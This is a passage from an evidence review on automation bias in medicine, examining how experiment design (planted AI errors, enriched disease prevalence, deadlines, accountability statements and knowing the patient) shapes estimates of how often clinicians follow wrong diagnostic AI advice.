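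The wrong lists influenced physicians even though accuracy fell only slightly. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), the same team found that 70% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the program's list also appeared on it, compared with 55% from physicians who did not see it. When the list lacked the right answer, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw it were still on it, again about 15 points more than without it. Accuracy fell by only 8 points, presumably because many of the diagnoses that the list displaced were also wrong. Harada and colleagues suggest that the program's 50% reliability may have contributed to the errors.

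### The same arithmetic with natural errors

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, planted no errors. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, many of them about diagnosis. The physicians then saw a language model's answer, with citations to the medical literature, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, 17 of them when the model was wrong.

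The model was wrong on about one question in eight, judging by the subset of questions that three physicians rated. That makes B about 16 points, H about 18 and the break-even rate about 47%. The formula predicts that if the researchers had selected questions so that the model was wrong on half of them, the result would have been a loss of about one point instead of a gain of twelve. Readers might then have concluded from the study that the tool was useless.

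The error rate can also decide which version of a tool looks best. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) fixed an AI's accuracy at 75% and compared four ways of presenting its advice. With the fullest display, participants followed right advice in 58.0% of all trials, up from 50.8% with the plainest, and followed wrong advice in 16.1%, up from 14.1%. They made better decisions overall because they agreed with the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. Agreeing more often helped because three suggestions in four were right. The share of right suggestions that participants followed rose by about 10 points, and the share of wrong ones by about 8. If half the suggestions had been wrong, the two changes would have almost cancelled out.

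### Distrust and inattention

These recalculations all assume that B and H stay the same when e changes. But people who notice many errors may stop trusting the program, which would lower both B and H, while people who rarely see it fail may stop checking it, which would raise H. Both effects would make any one wrong suggestion less likely to mislead participants in an experiment full of errors than clinicians who use reliable software every day.

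*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly, though not in medicine. The 193 participants, students and local residents in Western Australia, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions with the help of a program's recommendation. The program was correct in 90% of missions for a random half of the participants and in 65% for the others. After every mission, participants learned whether the program had been correct.

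Average trust in the program was 3.1 out of 5 in the 90% group and 2.3 in the 65% group. Participants in the 90% group accepted sound advice and correctly judged the information behind it in 93% of cases, compared with 88% in the 65% group. Overall, the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they rejected wrong advice. Rejections fell only among participants who saw a detailed display of the program's reasoning, from 76% with the less reliable program to 65% with the more reliable one. In this experiment, frequent errors clearly reduced B, but the evidence that they reduced H is weak.

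Older research gives stronger evidence of inattention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes work in which people monitoring an automated system noticed more of its failures when it failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. So frequent errors may make participants more careful, but still less careful than they would be without the AI.

Clinicians can learn distrust only from errors they notice. Gegoff and colleagues announced every error, but a clinician who completes a nine-case survey without learning the right answers may finish with the same opinion of the software. Medical studies do suggest that some learning occurs. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers' trust fell after they worked with an imperfect AI. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making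 in medicine* reports that wrong advice can reduce both clinicians' accuracy and their trust in the tool.

People may also adjust to an AI's error rate less than they should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten diagrams that an AI tool had attempted, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents between the first group and the last, but the tool's value to participants would have fallen by 20 cents if they had expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen.

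What people are told about a program's accuracy also affects how often they follow its errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images of dark and light cells with help from an AI that always erred on one type of image. In the first phase, participants told that the AI was "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of those images, compared with 20% for participants told that it was "80% correct" and 29% for participants told nothing. All three groups received the same advice from the AI. Experimenters who don't tell participants about planted errors may therefore get a larger H than a hospital that warns its staff, whatever the error rate.

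A more accurate AI makes fewer errors, so clinicians' reliance on it would have to rise sharply for total errors to increase. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* simulates this effect using figures from earlier studies of reliance. Raising the AI's accuracy from 50% to 90% increased the simulated clinicians' reliance by only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Novices' error rate on complex tasks fell from 41% to 9%, and total errors didn't increase in any group. The simulation can't reveal any inattention that was absent from the earlier studies.

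Months of good experience with a program are especially hard to imitate in an experiment. Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns, in an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, that even experienced radiologists who are used to a program performing well might overlook a decline after a software update. Her warning is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, which had fairly rare, natural errors, is consistent with it. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers went along with 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. But the readers were poor at the task without help, so they might have made many of the same mistakes alone.

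### When disease is rare

Researchers usually include extra disease as well as extra AI errors in their case sets, and the extra disease can change how clinicians read even without any software. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched displays for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. This prevalence effect seems to occur mainly because people who expect a target to be rare raise their threshold for reporting one and give up searching sooner.

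The effect also appears with medical images. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in blood images. When 10% of the images showed such a cell, students missed 51% of those images, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A second opinion protects less against misses when everyone has the same reason to overlook the same thing. In another experiment, on a medical crowdsourcing platform, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Contributors missed fewer of these images when 50% of the separate feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. Practice cases in a vignette study could shift participants' thresholds in the same way.

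The effect is harder to show among specialists at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the cases they read. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% of the same cancers in the test. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed at work. False alarms rose from 20% to 27% in the test, but that difference could be due to chance.

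Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. They argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient is waiting for the result. The pattern of more misses and fewer false alarms also fits laboratory findings on rare targets. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in missed lesions when lesions were rare, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy.

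Adding targets doesn't necessarily make people better at telling targets from non-targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the real targets, but in one experiment their false alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, which cancelled the gain in discrimination.

### The Karolinska mammograms

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) combined an enriched set of mammograms with AI advice. The mammograms came from 758 women who had attended screening at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women (379) were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years.

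Three experienced radiologists followed the Swedish screening routine. Two read each examination independently, and if either saw something suspicious, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman for more tests. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a score. The program used a threshold from an earlier study, chosen to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. The researchers compared the decisions from both sessions with those of the hospital's original screening radiologists.

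| Reading | Women with cancer recalled (sensitivity) | Healthy women not recalled (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched test without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched test with AI | 75% | 86% |

With AI, the readers missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Someone who saw only the results of the two test sessions might conclude that the program would make screening less sensitive.

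The original readings make that conclusion doubtful, because sensitivity in ordinary screening was never as high as 81%. The readers reached that figure by recalling a third of the healthy women, which no screening programme could do. In the MASAI trial of AI-supported screening, hospitals recalled about 2% of all women, according to Sánchez. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously became quicker to recall. The program, with a threshold suited to ordinary screening, then moved them partway back towards their usual practice.

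Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift in the threshold from a general increase in mistakes caused by trusting wrong output. A shift in the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another, and its direction depends on where the reader's threshold started. Radiologists at work already recall few healthy women, so the same program might hardly affect them, or might even make them recall more. The six-point loss of sensitivity therefore poorly predicts the effect in a clinic, where even the direction of the change is uncertain.

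The comparison with the original readings is also imperfect, because the study's readers were not the radiologists who had made the original decisions. They also worked without earlier mammograms, biopsy histories or reports of symptoms, and a reader with less information may recall more women to be safe. The difference between 61% and 81% therefore can't all be attributed to rarity. The session with AI always came second, so practice may have contributed to the difference between the two test sessions.

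### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Correcting a result for the true error rate also assumes that planted errors mislead clinicians as much as the program's real errors would. Some real errors are much less convincing than anything a researcher would plant. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* tested programs that look for brain bleeds on 3,902 emergency scans, and showed false alarms that a human reader could often dismiss easily. If most real errors are like these, experiments with carefully written errors exaggerate H.

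Other errors involve features that do look like disease. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the false alarms included harmless variations in blood vessels that can resemble an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

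The presentation of a natural error can matter as much as its content. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians in their dermatology study whether the model's citations supported its answer. In cases where the physician was initially right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so doubt about an answer could have affected their ratings. Still, an experimenter who plants a wrong diagnosis without a citation may get a much smaller H than one who adds a convincing reference.

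The Milan team made its planted errors plausible by moving the AI's rating up or down by a single category. Radiologists followed the altered rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own assessment. In a later session, when the program also displayed a heatmap, the figure fell to 18%. Jabbour and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from heatmaps with their biased model. The difference may be because the Milan researchers altered the ratings but not the analysis of the images. If the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, they could contradict a planted rating and help radiologists notice it. With a natural error, the heatmap and the rating would come from the same analysis.

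Researchers also decide which cases receive the errors. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a lung cancer study, planted false alarms on eight normal chest X-rays. These cases were hard, and radiologists without AI correctly called them normal only 49% of the time. With the false alarm, in one version of the display, they did so 14% of the time, so it made them lose at least seven in ten of the right answers they would have given. On easier X-rays they would have had more right answers to lose but better reasons to keep them, and the eight cases can't show which of these matters more. Natural errors also seem to do most damage where the evidence is faint. The Karolinska readers were more likely to drop a correct suspicion of cancer when the signs were subtle than when the mammogram showed, for example, small calcium deposits.

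A clumsy planted error could also make participants wary for the rest of the experiment. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people's ratings of an AI depended on how many times it failed to detect a person and on whether those failures seemed plausible. By contrast, Anthis and colleagues found no clear difference in bids between people who had watched the tool fail on easy diagrams and those who had watched it fail on hard ones.

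Researchers can use errors that a program has really made instead of inventing them. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did this with the same brand of mammography software as the Karolinska team. Of their 60 cases, 14 were cancers that the program had missed and 14 were false alarms. Ten readers from the British screening service read all 60 without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On the missed cancers, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the false alarms, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they did better with wrong advice than with none. H was therefore about 32 points for missed cancers and −18 for false alarms, a difference that a single figure for wrong advice would have hidden.

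The test by Taib and colleagues used real errors but showed missed cancers far more often than they occur in screening. They made up 23% of the test cases. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of studies covering 447,676 screening examinations, puts them at between 0.02% and 0.12%, depending on the program's threshold. A reader who met a missed cancer in every fourth or fifth test case might meet one in every 800 or more examinations at work. Even compared with the review's highest rate, the test exaggerated the frequency of missed cancers about two-hundredfold. False alarms are much more common, at 11% to 72% in the review, and the test may have made them rarer than they would be with some settings.

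### Which way the distortions push

If an experiment plants errors more often than the software makes them, wrong advice spoils more diagnoses in the experiment than it would in practice, and the software looks worse overall. The direction of this distortion is certain, and its size is easy to calculate from B, H and the true error rate for each kind of mistake.

Distrust and inattention probably have the opposite effect, because they make participants less responsive to each suggestion than clinicians who use reliable software. The evidence comes largely from outside medicine and is stronger for B than for H. In the example with B = 10 and H = 20, this is very unlikely to change the verdict on the software, because at an error rate of 10%, H would have to reach 90 points before the harm equalled the benefit. It could still distort a forecast of harm. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 10%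 reduces spoiled diagnoses from 10 per 100 cases to 2 if H stays at 20, but only to 4 if inattention doubles H.

Adding diseased patients to a set of vignettes probably makes clinicians look better at finding disease than they are at work, and worse at recognising healthy people. It is unclear whether this exaggerates or conceals the software's influence, because a program can raise or lower a clinician's threshold for diagnosing disease.

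Unrealistic planted errors could also bias the result in either direction. Researchers may write errors that are more persuasive than a program's typical mistake, or they may leave out the citations and matching images that make a real mistake convincing. They may plant errors in cases where clinicians are easily swayed, or in cases that clinicians would usually get wrong without the program. Correcting for the error rate doesn't remove any of this uncertainty, because the correction takes H as given.

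## Do clinicians treat advice differently with a real patient, a deadline and something at stake?

Even if an experiment exactly reproduced the kind and number of errors a program makes, its participants would still be responding to a written case. The patient in the case can't get worse, no other patients are waiting, and participants can't get any information beyond what the text gives them. Any of these differences from practice could change the switching rate, and some may raise it while others lower it.

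### Ten seconds per image

It isn't obvious in advance whether deadlines make wrong advice more dangerous. A clinician in a hurry may accept a suggestion without taking the time to check it, or may ignore it because even reading it takes time. In simulations by Cusacovich and colleagues, consultations averaged 364 seconds with the AI assistant and 329 seconds without it, and a doctor who is running late may not want to take the extra 35 seconds.

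The most direct medical test is the tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. In both rounds, one without AI and one with it, half of the images had a ten-second on-screen countdown, after which participants could do little more with the image. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, and these errors were real rather than planted by the researchers.

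The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure. A sample needs at least that share for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist puts a sample above that threshold when it is really below, the laboratory may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
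| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI's figure (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right estimates that wrong advice overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 estimates, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The rise in reliance is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017), but it is small. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI figure of 60% would settle on 49.6% without the countdown and 50.8% with it. A difference of about one point will seldom move an estimate across the 25% threshold, which may be why the number of switches stayed the same. Each step up the experience scale, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15 years, went with a fall of 0.06 in reliance, about the same size as the rise with the countdown.

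Deadlines could still affect switching despite the equal counts. With 19 switches in each set of 280, the true rates could differ by about four percentage points in either direction, which is large relative to a rate of about 7%. It is also unclear whether the countdown made errors larger. The eight-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 13 points because there were few estimates and they varied widely, and the researchers reported no statistical test for it.

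Rosbach and colleagues divide these 38 switches by all 560 AI-aided estimates to get their 7% rate of automation bias. Those estimates include cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so experts must have switched in more than 7% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. In the same data, right advice corrected only 29 wrong classifications. The AI therefore spoiled more classifications than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error.

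The countdown made the experts less accurate without AI as well, so clinicians in a hurry may have fewer right answers that wrong advice could change. In the harm chain, a deadline could raise s, the switching rate, while lowering c, the chance that the clinician would have been right unaided. The number of switches from a right answer to a wrong one depends on both, so it could rise or fall.

### Why findings on time pressure conflict

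Rosbach and colleagues cite some experiments in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and others in which they relied less. An earlier paper by the same team, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), gives almost the same reliance figures (0.49 and 0.55), but it appears to analyse the same 560 estimates, so it isn't independent support. It also reports that the experts' average confidence hardly changed under the countdown (3.65 and 3.63 out of 5), even though they relied more on the AI.

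The experiments conflict partly because they use automation of different quality. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller in which people used a highly reliable program. Given enough time, they tended to ignore its recommendations and did worse than the program alone. Under time pressure, they complied more and did as well as the program or better. Pressure improved their results because the program was seldom wrong. The same compliance with a poor program would have produced more errors, and people who notice that a program is poor may not comply at all.

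The timing of the advice also matters. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people advice before they answered with showing it only after they had given their own answer. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were significantly faster, presumably because they could rely on it instead of working out most of the answer themselves. An experiment that asks for a diagnosis before showing the advice may therefore find a smaller effect of time pressure than one that shows the advice immediately.

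The same paper found that people who had once worked under time pressure performed in much the same way after it was removed. This is a problem for any experiment in which the same people work with and without a deadline. In the pathology experiment, a random half of the participants began each round with the countdown. If they kept hurrying afterwards, the "no countdown" figures include some of the countdown's effect, and the true rise in reliance is larger than 0.06.

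Researchers also measure different things, which can lead them to different conclusions. In the pathology data, time pressure appeared to affect the weight given to the advice but not the number of switches.

A countdown on each slide poorly reproduces the time pressure of clinical work. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists feel pressed by the number of specimens waiting, not by a timer on each one. A pathologist at work can spend two minutes on a difficult slide and make up the time on easy ones, but the countdown made that impossible.

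### Interruptions and workload

Interruptions are easier to reproduce in an experiment than a long day. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe drugs for nine invented patients. Although the task was prescribing rather than diagnosis, the students faced a similar choice between the software's opinion and their own. Each patient's list contained one drug dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios the software correctly warned about that drug, in a third there were no warnings, and in the rest the software missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

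Students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without software alerts and in 78% with faulty alerts. They left out the safe drug in 7% of scenarios without alerts and in 64% with faulty ones. They made these errors even though the program included a standard drug reference and the researchers had told them to take the same care as with a real patient and warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong.

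In some scenarios, the program interrupted students while they were reading drug information and made them calculate a dose before continuing. When the alerts were faulty, interrupted students missed the dangerous drug almost exactly as often as uninterrupted students. They followed the false alarm 9.7 percentage points less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Students also did not make more of either error when a scenario contained 17 pieces of information instead of six.

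The best experiment on interruptions found no sign that they make automation bias worse. But it had a good chance of detecting only large differences, of about 25 points, and students who missed 78% of the dangerous drugs without interruptions could not do much worse. One interruption per patient may also have been too few to tire them. Other researchers have found that extra complexity does increase reliance (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*). Their explanation is that people rely on the AI to save mental effort.

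Cusacovich and colleagues measured workload more roughly, by counting how many simulated consultations each physician had completed in the previous two hours. The AI assistant seemed to improve overall accuracy less when that number was high, but the result was compatible with no effect (p = 0.08). A smaller improvement in overall accuracy also doesn't show whether wrong suggestions became more or less harmful, because a busy physician who ignores the assistant avoids its bad suggestions as well as missing its good ones.

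*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records of 117,063 CT scans, read by 389 radiologists over years of real work. During this period, their large academic health system introduced AI software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists rejected the finding 30% of the time in the first year but only 12% by the second. Over the whole period, the number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4.

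Radiologists may have rejected flags less often because they learned that the flags were usually right, so Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues don't conclude that busier radiologists stopped checking. The software's interface also improved during these years. Ten scans a month are a small part of a radiologist's work, so the doubling is weak evidence of how busy anyone was. Without knowing which flags were wrong, nobody can tell whether the falling rejection rate was good or bad for patients. Death rates were roughly unchanged after the software arrived, but a comparison of all patients could easily miss harm to the few whose scans the AI misread.

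A busy ward may plausibly make bias worse, as Martínez and Martínez suggest, but the experiments don't establish that it does. Countdowns seem to increase reliance slightly, interruptions have shown no effect, and nobody has measured how a full shift changes the switching rate. We don't know whether vignette experiments overstate or understate the bias in practice.

### Experts at work and people with nothing to lose

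A survey participant loses nothing by giving a wrong answer, but at work the same answer could injure a patient. That risk is a strong reason to check the software before believing it, so it should make clinicians less likely to switch to the software's answer. Clinicians may also fear a complaint or a lawsuit, which might make them more likely to switch. A doctor may find it harder to defend overruling software that turned out to be right than following software that turned out to be wrong.

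Ziadeh and Knoche tried to explain why some studies of AI advice find automation bias and others don't. They say nine studies found it, but they describe ten. Five of the ten recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave them tasks they had no knowledge of or interest in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited experts but gave them tasks outside their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Only three had experts do tasks from their own work, and the evidence of bias in those three was much weaker. All four studies that found no automation bias also had experts do their own kind of work.

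This pattern fits the idea that people don't bother to check advice when they have nothing at stake. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, and Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that many do as little as they can get away with. But crowd workers also know less about the subject, and many of the studies that found bias asked for predictions about the future, which are harder to check than a diagnosis. Nobody randomly assigned the same experts to work with and without consequences.

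Clinicians in vignette experiments fall between the two groups because they have expertise and a familiar task but no real patient. The experiments by Jabbour and colleagues show that expertise and familiarity aren't enough to prevent bias. The survey is a good reason not to apply results from crowd workers to doctors, but a much weaker reason to think that doctors would be harder to mislead on a ward than in a vignette.

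Experimenters can create a small stake by paying for right answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who received a bonus for accuracy were no more accurate overall and over-relied on the AI just as often, although they seemed to do better on harder items. The paper also cites earlier work in which larger payments reduced over-reliance. Neither result is strong evidence about how clinicians behave in a hospital, because the raters weren't clinicians and a bonus is a weak substitute for responsibility for a sick patient.

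Higher stakes don't necessarily make clinicians more attentive. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers among their own patients than in a test, even though a missed cancer could harm someone only in real practice.

### Telling physicians that they are responsible

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to an experiment on accountability. The trial recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform, and the analysis included the 96 who passed the attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national licensing examination, half easy and half difficult. After giving a diagnosis for a vignette, they saw one from GPT-5.2 with its reasons and could revise their own if the two differed.

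Liu and Wu randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. The control group received no statement about responsibility. A second group read that the physician was fully responsible for the diagnosis, and a third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. Physicians in the fourth, "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

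| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to +9.8) |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to +0.7) |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (+4.3 to +20.7) |

The full-responsibility group matters most for vignettes, because in practice the doctor usually carries most of the liability. Reading a statement that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Accountability may have little influence on how physicians use advice, or a sentence on a screen may not make them feel accountable. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because Liu and Wu didn't ask the physicians how responsible they felt, and no physician faced any consequence for a wrong answer. The confidence interval also includes a gain or loss of nine points.

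Liu and Wu raise the possibility that the physicians with equal responsibility relaxed because someone else shared the blame. The average gap between these physicians' confidence and their accuracy was also larger, at 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 in the control group.

Another result makes it harder to accept. The equal and dynamic groups revised their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the control group, yet one finished 22 points ahead of the other. If GPT-5.2 was usually right about examination questions, physicians who revised more often after seeing its answers should have gained accuracy rather than lost it. Liu and Wu describe no seeded errors and report no switching rate, so their results don't show how many revisions replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

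The dynamic group's success may also have little to do with responsibility. A reminder that appears at the moment of disagreement makes the physician stop and think, and a reminder about anything else might have worked as well. A hospital could use such a prompt whatever the reason it works, but its effect can't be used to measure how real accountability changes behaviour.

Vignettes probably overstate how often clinicians change their answers to match the software's advice, because clinicians have more reason to check that advice when a real patient could be harmed. The evidence is weak, and fear of blame could have the opposite effect where following the software looks safer for the doctor.

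### Cardiologists who knew the patient

A clinician who has met the patient has evidence that the software lacks. The patient's colour, a remark about last week's fall or a memory of an earlier test may count against a wrong suggestion. Meeting the patient may also strengthen the clinician's sense of responsibility.

When an ECG is recorded, a computer prints its interpretation on the tracing and a doctor confirms or corrects it. Anh and colleagues (2006) studied cases where the computer was wrong. Cardiologists who had ordered the ECG themselves misread it 6% of the time. Cardiologists who were overreading, which means checking tracings for the record without knowledge of the patient, misread it 28% of the time.

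The gap is larger than most effects in this field, and both groups were cardiologists doing real work. But nobody assigned the tracings at random. A cardiologist orders ECGs for particular patients, often with a known heart problem, while an overreader may receive tracings from every department in the hospital, so the computer's mistakes may have been more obvious in one set than in the other. Overreaders may also have worked through long batches with little time for each tracing, and the two groups may have differed in skill or experience.

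The mix of errors would have to differ greatly between the two groups to explain the whole gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that any cardiologist spots an obvious computer error 98% of the time and a subtle one 50% of the time, whether or not they know the patient. To produce the two results, 92% of the errors would have to be obvious in the first group and only 46% in the second. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap, and fatigue or haste among overreaders could account for more of it.

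The comparison also can't show why the cardiologist who ordered the ECG read it better. That cardiologist knew the patient's history, had probably seen the patient in person, and was responsible for what happened next, and any of these might be the reason. The figures don't give a switching rate either, because some overreaders would have misread the tracing even without the computer's interpretation.

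A randomised version would send cardiologists the same tracings and the same wrong computer readings, with or without the patient's notes. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment with chest X-rays, in which 33 radiologists read each case under all four combinations of AI advice and clinical history, each given or withheld. Comparing the four conditions could show whether knowing the history protects against bad advice, but the paper pools the readings with and without history. Even that comparison would measure only the effect of reading the notes, not of having met the patient.

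If the difference found by Anh and colleagues is even partly due to knowing the patient, vignettes overstate how often a treating doctor would accept a wrong suggestion. How much they overstate it depends on the vignette. A detailed history gives readers more information to check the software's suggestion against than an overreader has, but less than a doctor at the bedside has.

A correction for the absence of real patients doesn't apply to every clinician. Many radiologists, pathologists and ECG overreaders seldom meet the patients whose scans, slides and ECGs they interpret, so an experiment without patients resembles their ordinary work. Much diagnostic AI is used in these specialties.

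The overreaders' results also matter for a later step in the harm chain. Hospitals use overreading partly to catch mistakes, but a reader who tends to accept the computer's interpretation is a poor safeguard against its errors. For this reason, Emergency Medicine Cases' *ECG Computer interpretation errors* advises emergency doctors to be sceptical of the final interpretation recorded on an ECG. A second reader who sees the same wrong suggestion and knows less about the patient may do little to reduce u, the chance that nobody catches the error in time.

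Patients can also mislead a doctor by suggesting a diagnosis, and Martínez and Martínez note that this has become more common as patients look up their symptoms online. A patient who has asked a chatbot may arrive with the same wrong diagnosis that the doctor's software then proposes, and the doctor could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation. No experiment on contact with patients has tested that combination.

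### A case that unfolds

Most vignettes give the doctor the relevant facts. In a clinic, the doctor starts with a complaint and has to find the rest by asking questions, examining the patient and ordering tests. Software that makes a suggestion early in this process can influence which facts the doctor learns.

Suppose a woman comes in with chest tightness and shortness of breath, and the software suggests a panic attack. The doctor asks about stress, sleep and earlier attacks, and the answers seem to fit. She also has a swollen calf, which could be a sign of a clot that has travelled to her lungs, but the doctor doesn't ask about her legs and she doesn't think to mention them. A vignette would include the swollen calf, so participants would have a good reason to reject the software's suggestion.

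A switching rate doesn't include this kind of error, because the doctor never held the right diagnosis and so couldn't abandon it. A forecaster could count it in the harm chain only by knowing that the same doctor would have asked about the legs without the software.

Martínez and Martínez distinguish between vignettes that give all the information at once, those that reveal it in stages, and those that let participants request it. Only in the last kind can a suggestion influence what information participants look for. They also cite research in which physicians who saw a striking but misleading feature early in a case tended to settle on a diagnosis too soon and then look for evidence to support it. A confident suggestion from a computer might have the same effect.

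Cusacovich and colleagues came closest to testing this, by simulating consultations in which a language model played the patient and answered only the questions the physician asked. The AI assistant could not see the case file, so if the physician did not ask a question, neither of them learned the answer. While the physician talked, the assistant displayed possible diagnoses and suggested further questions and examinations.

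The assistant's wrong suggestions may have drawn physicians into some errors, but the design can't show whether steering played a part, because nobody diagnosed the same cases from a complete written description and the researchers compared only diagnoses, not the questions that led to them. The assistant may also have steered physicians well. Accuracy with it was 44 points higher in the hardest quarter of the cases. In the easiest quarter, accuracy was about 8 points lower, perhaps because its prompts distracted physicians from a diagnosis they would have reached anyway. But the researchers ranked the cases' difficulty by how well unaided physicians did in the same study, so luck will have exaggerated both differences.

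The timing of advice matters even when all the facts are available. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which people relied more on an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming a view, and made better decisions if they formed a view first. Participants in before-and-after experiments form a view first, but clinicians at work often see the software's finding immediately. The program that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied moves a suspicious scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and marks it with an orange alert, so the radiologist may know that the AI flagged the scan before opening it. Before-and-after experiments may therefore understate the influence of software that shows its finding first.

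A suggestion can also outlast the consultation in which it appeared. Electronic records prominently display earlier diagnoses, triage labels and reasons for referral, and Martínez and Martínez point out that any of these can shape the next clinician's thinking. If a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion and records it, a colleague who reads the record will see a doctor's diagnosis and may not know it came from a computer.

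Time also helps the patient when a later test or a failed treatment exposes the error. The simulated consultations left this out because they ended before any laboratory test or scan.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues provide a little evidence from follow-up scans. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had read, 1,375 had another within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had rejected the AI's report of a clot on the first scan, the same disagreement never recurred on the second. Where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, both found no clot on the second scan in 54% of cases.

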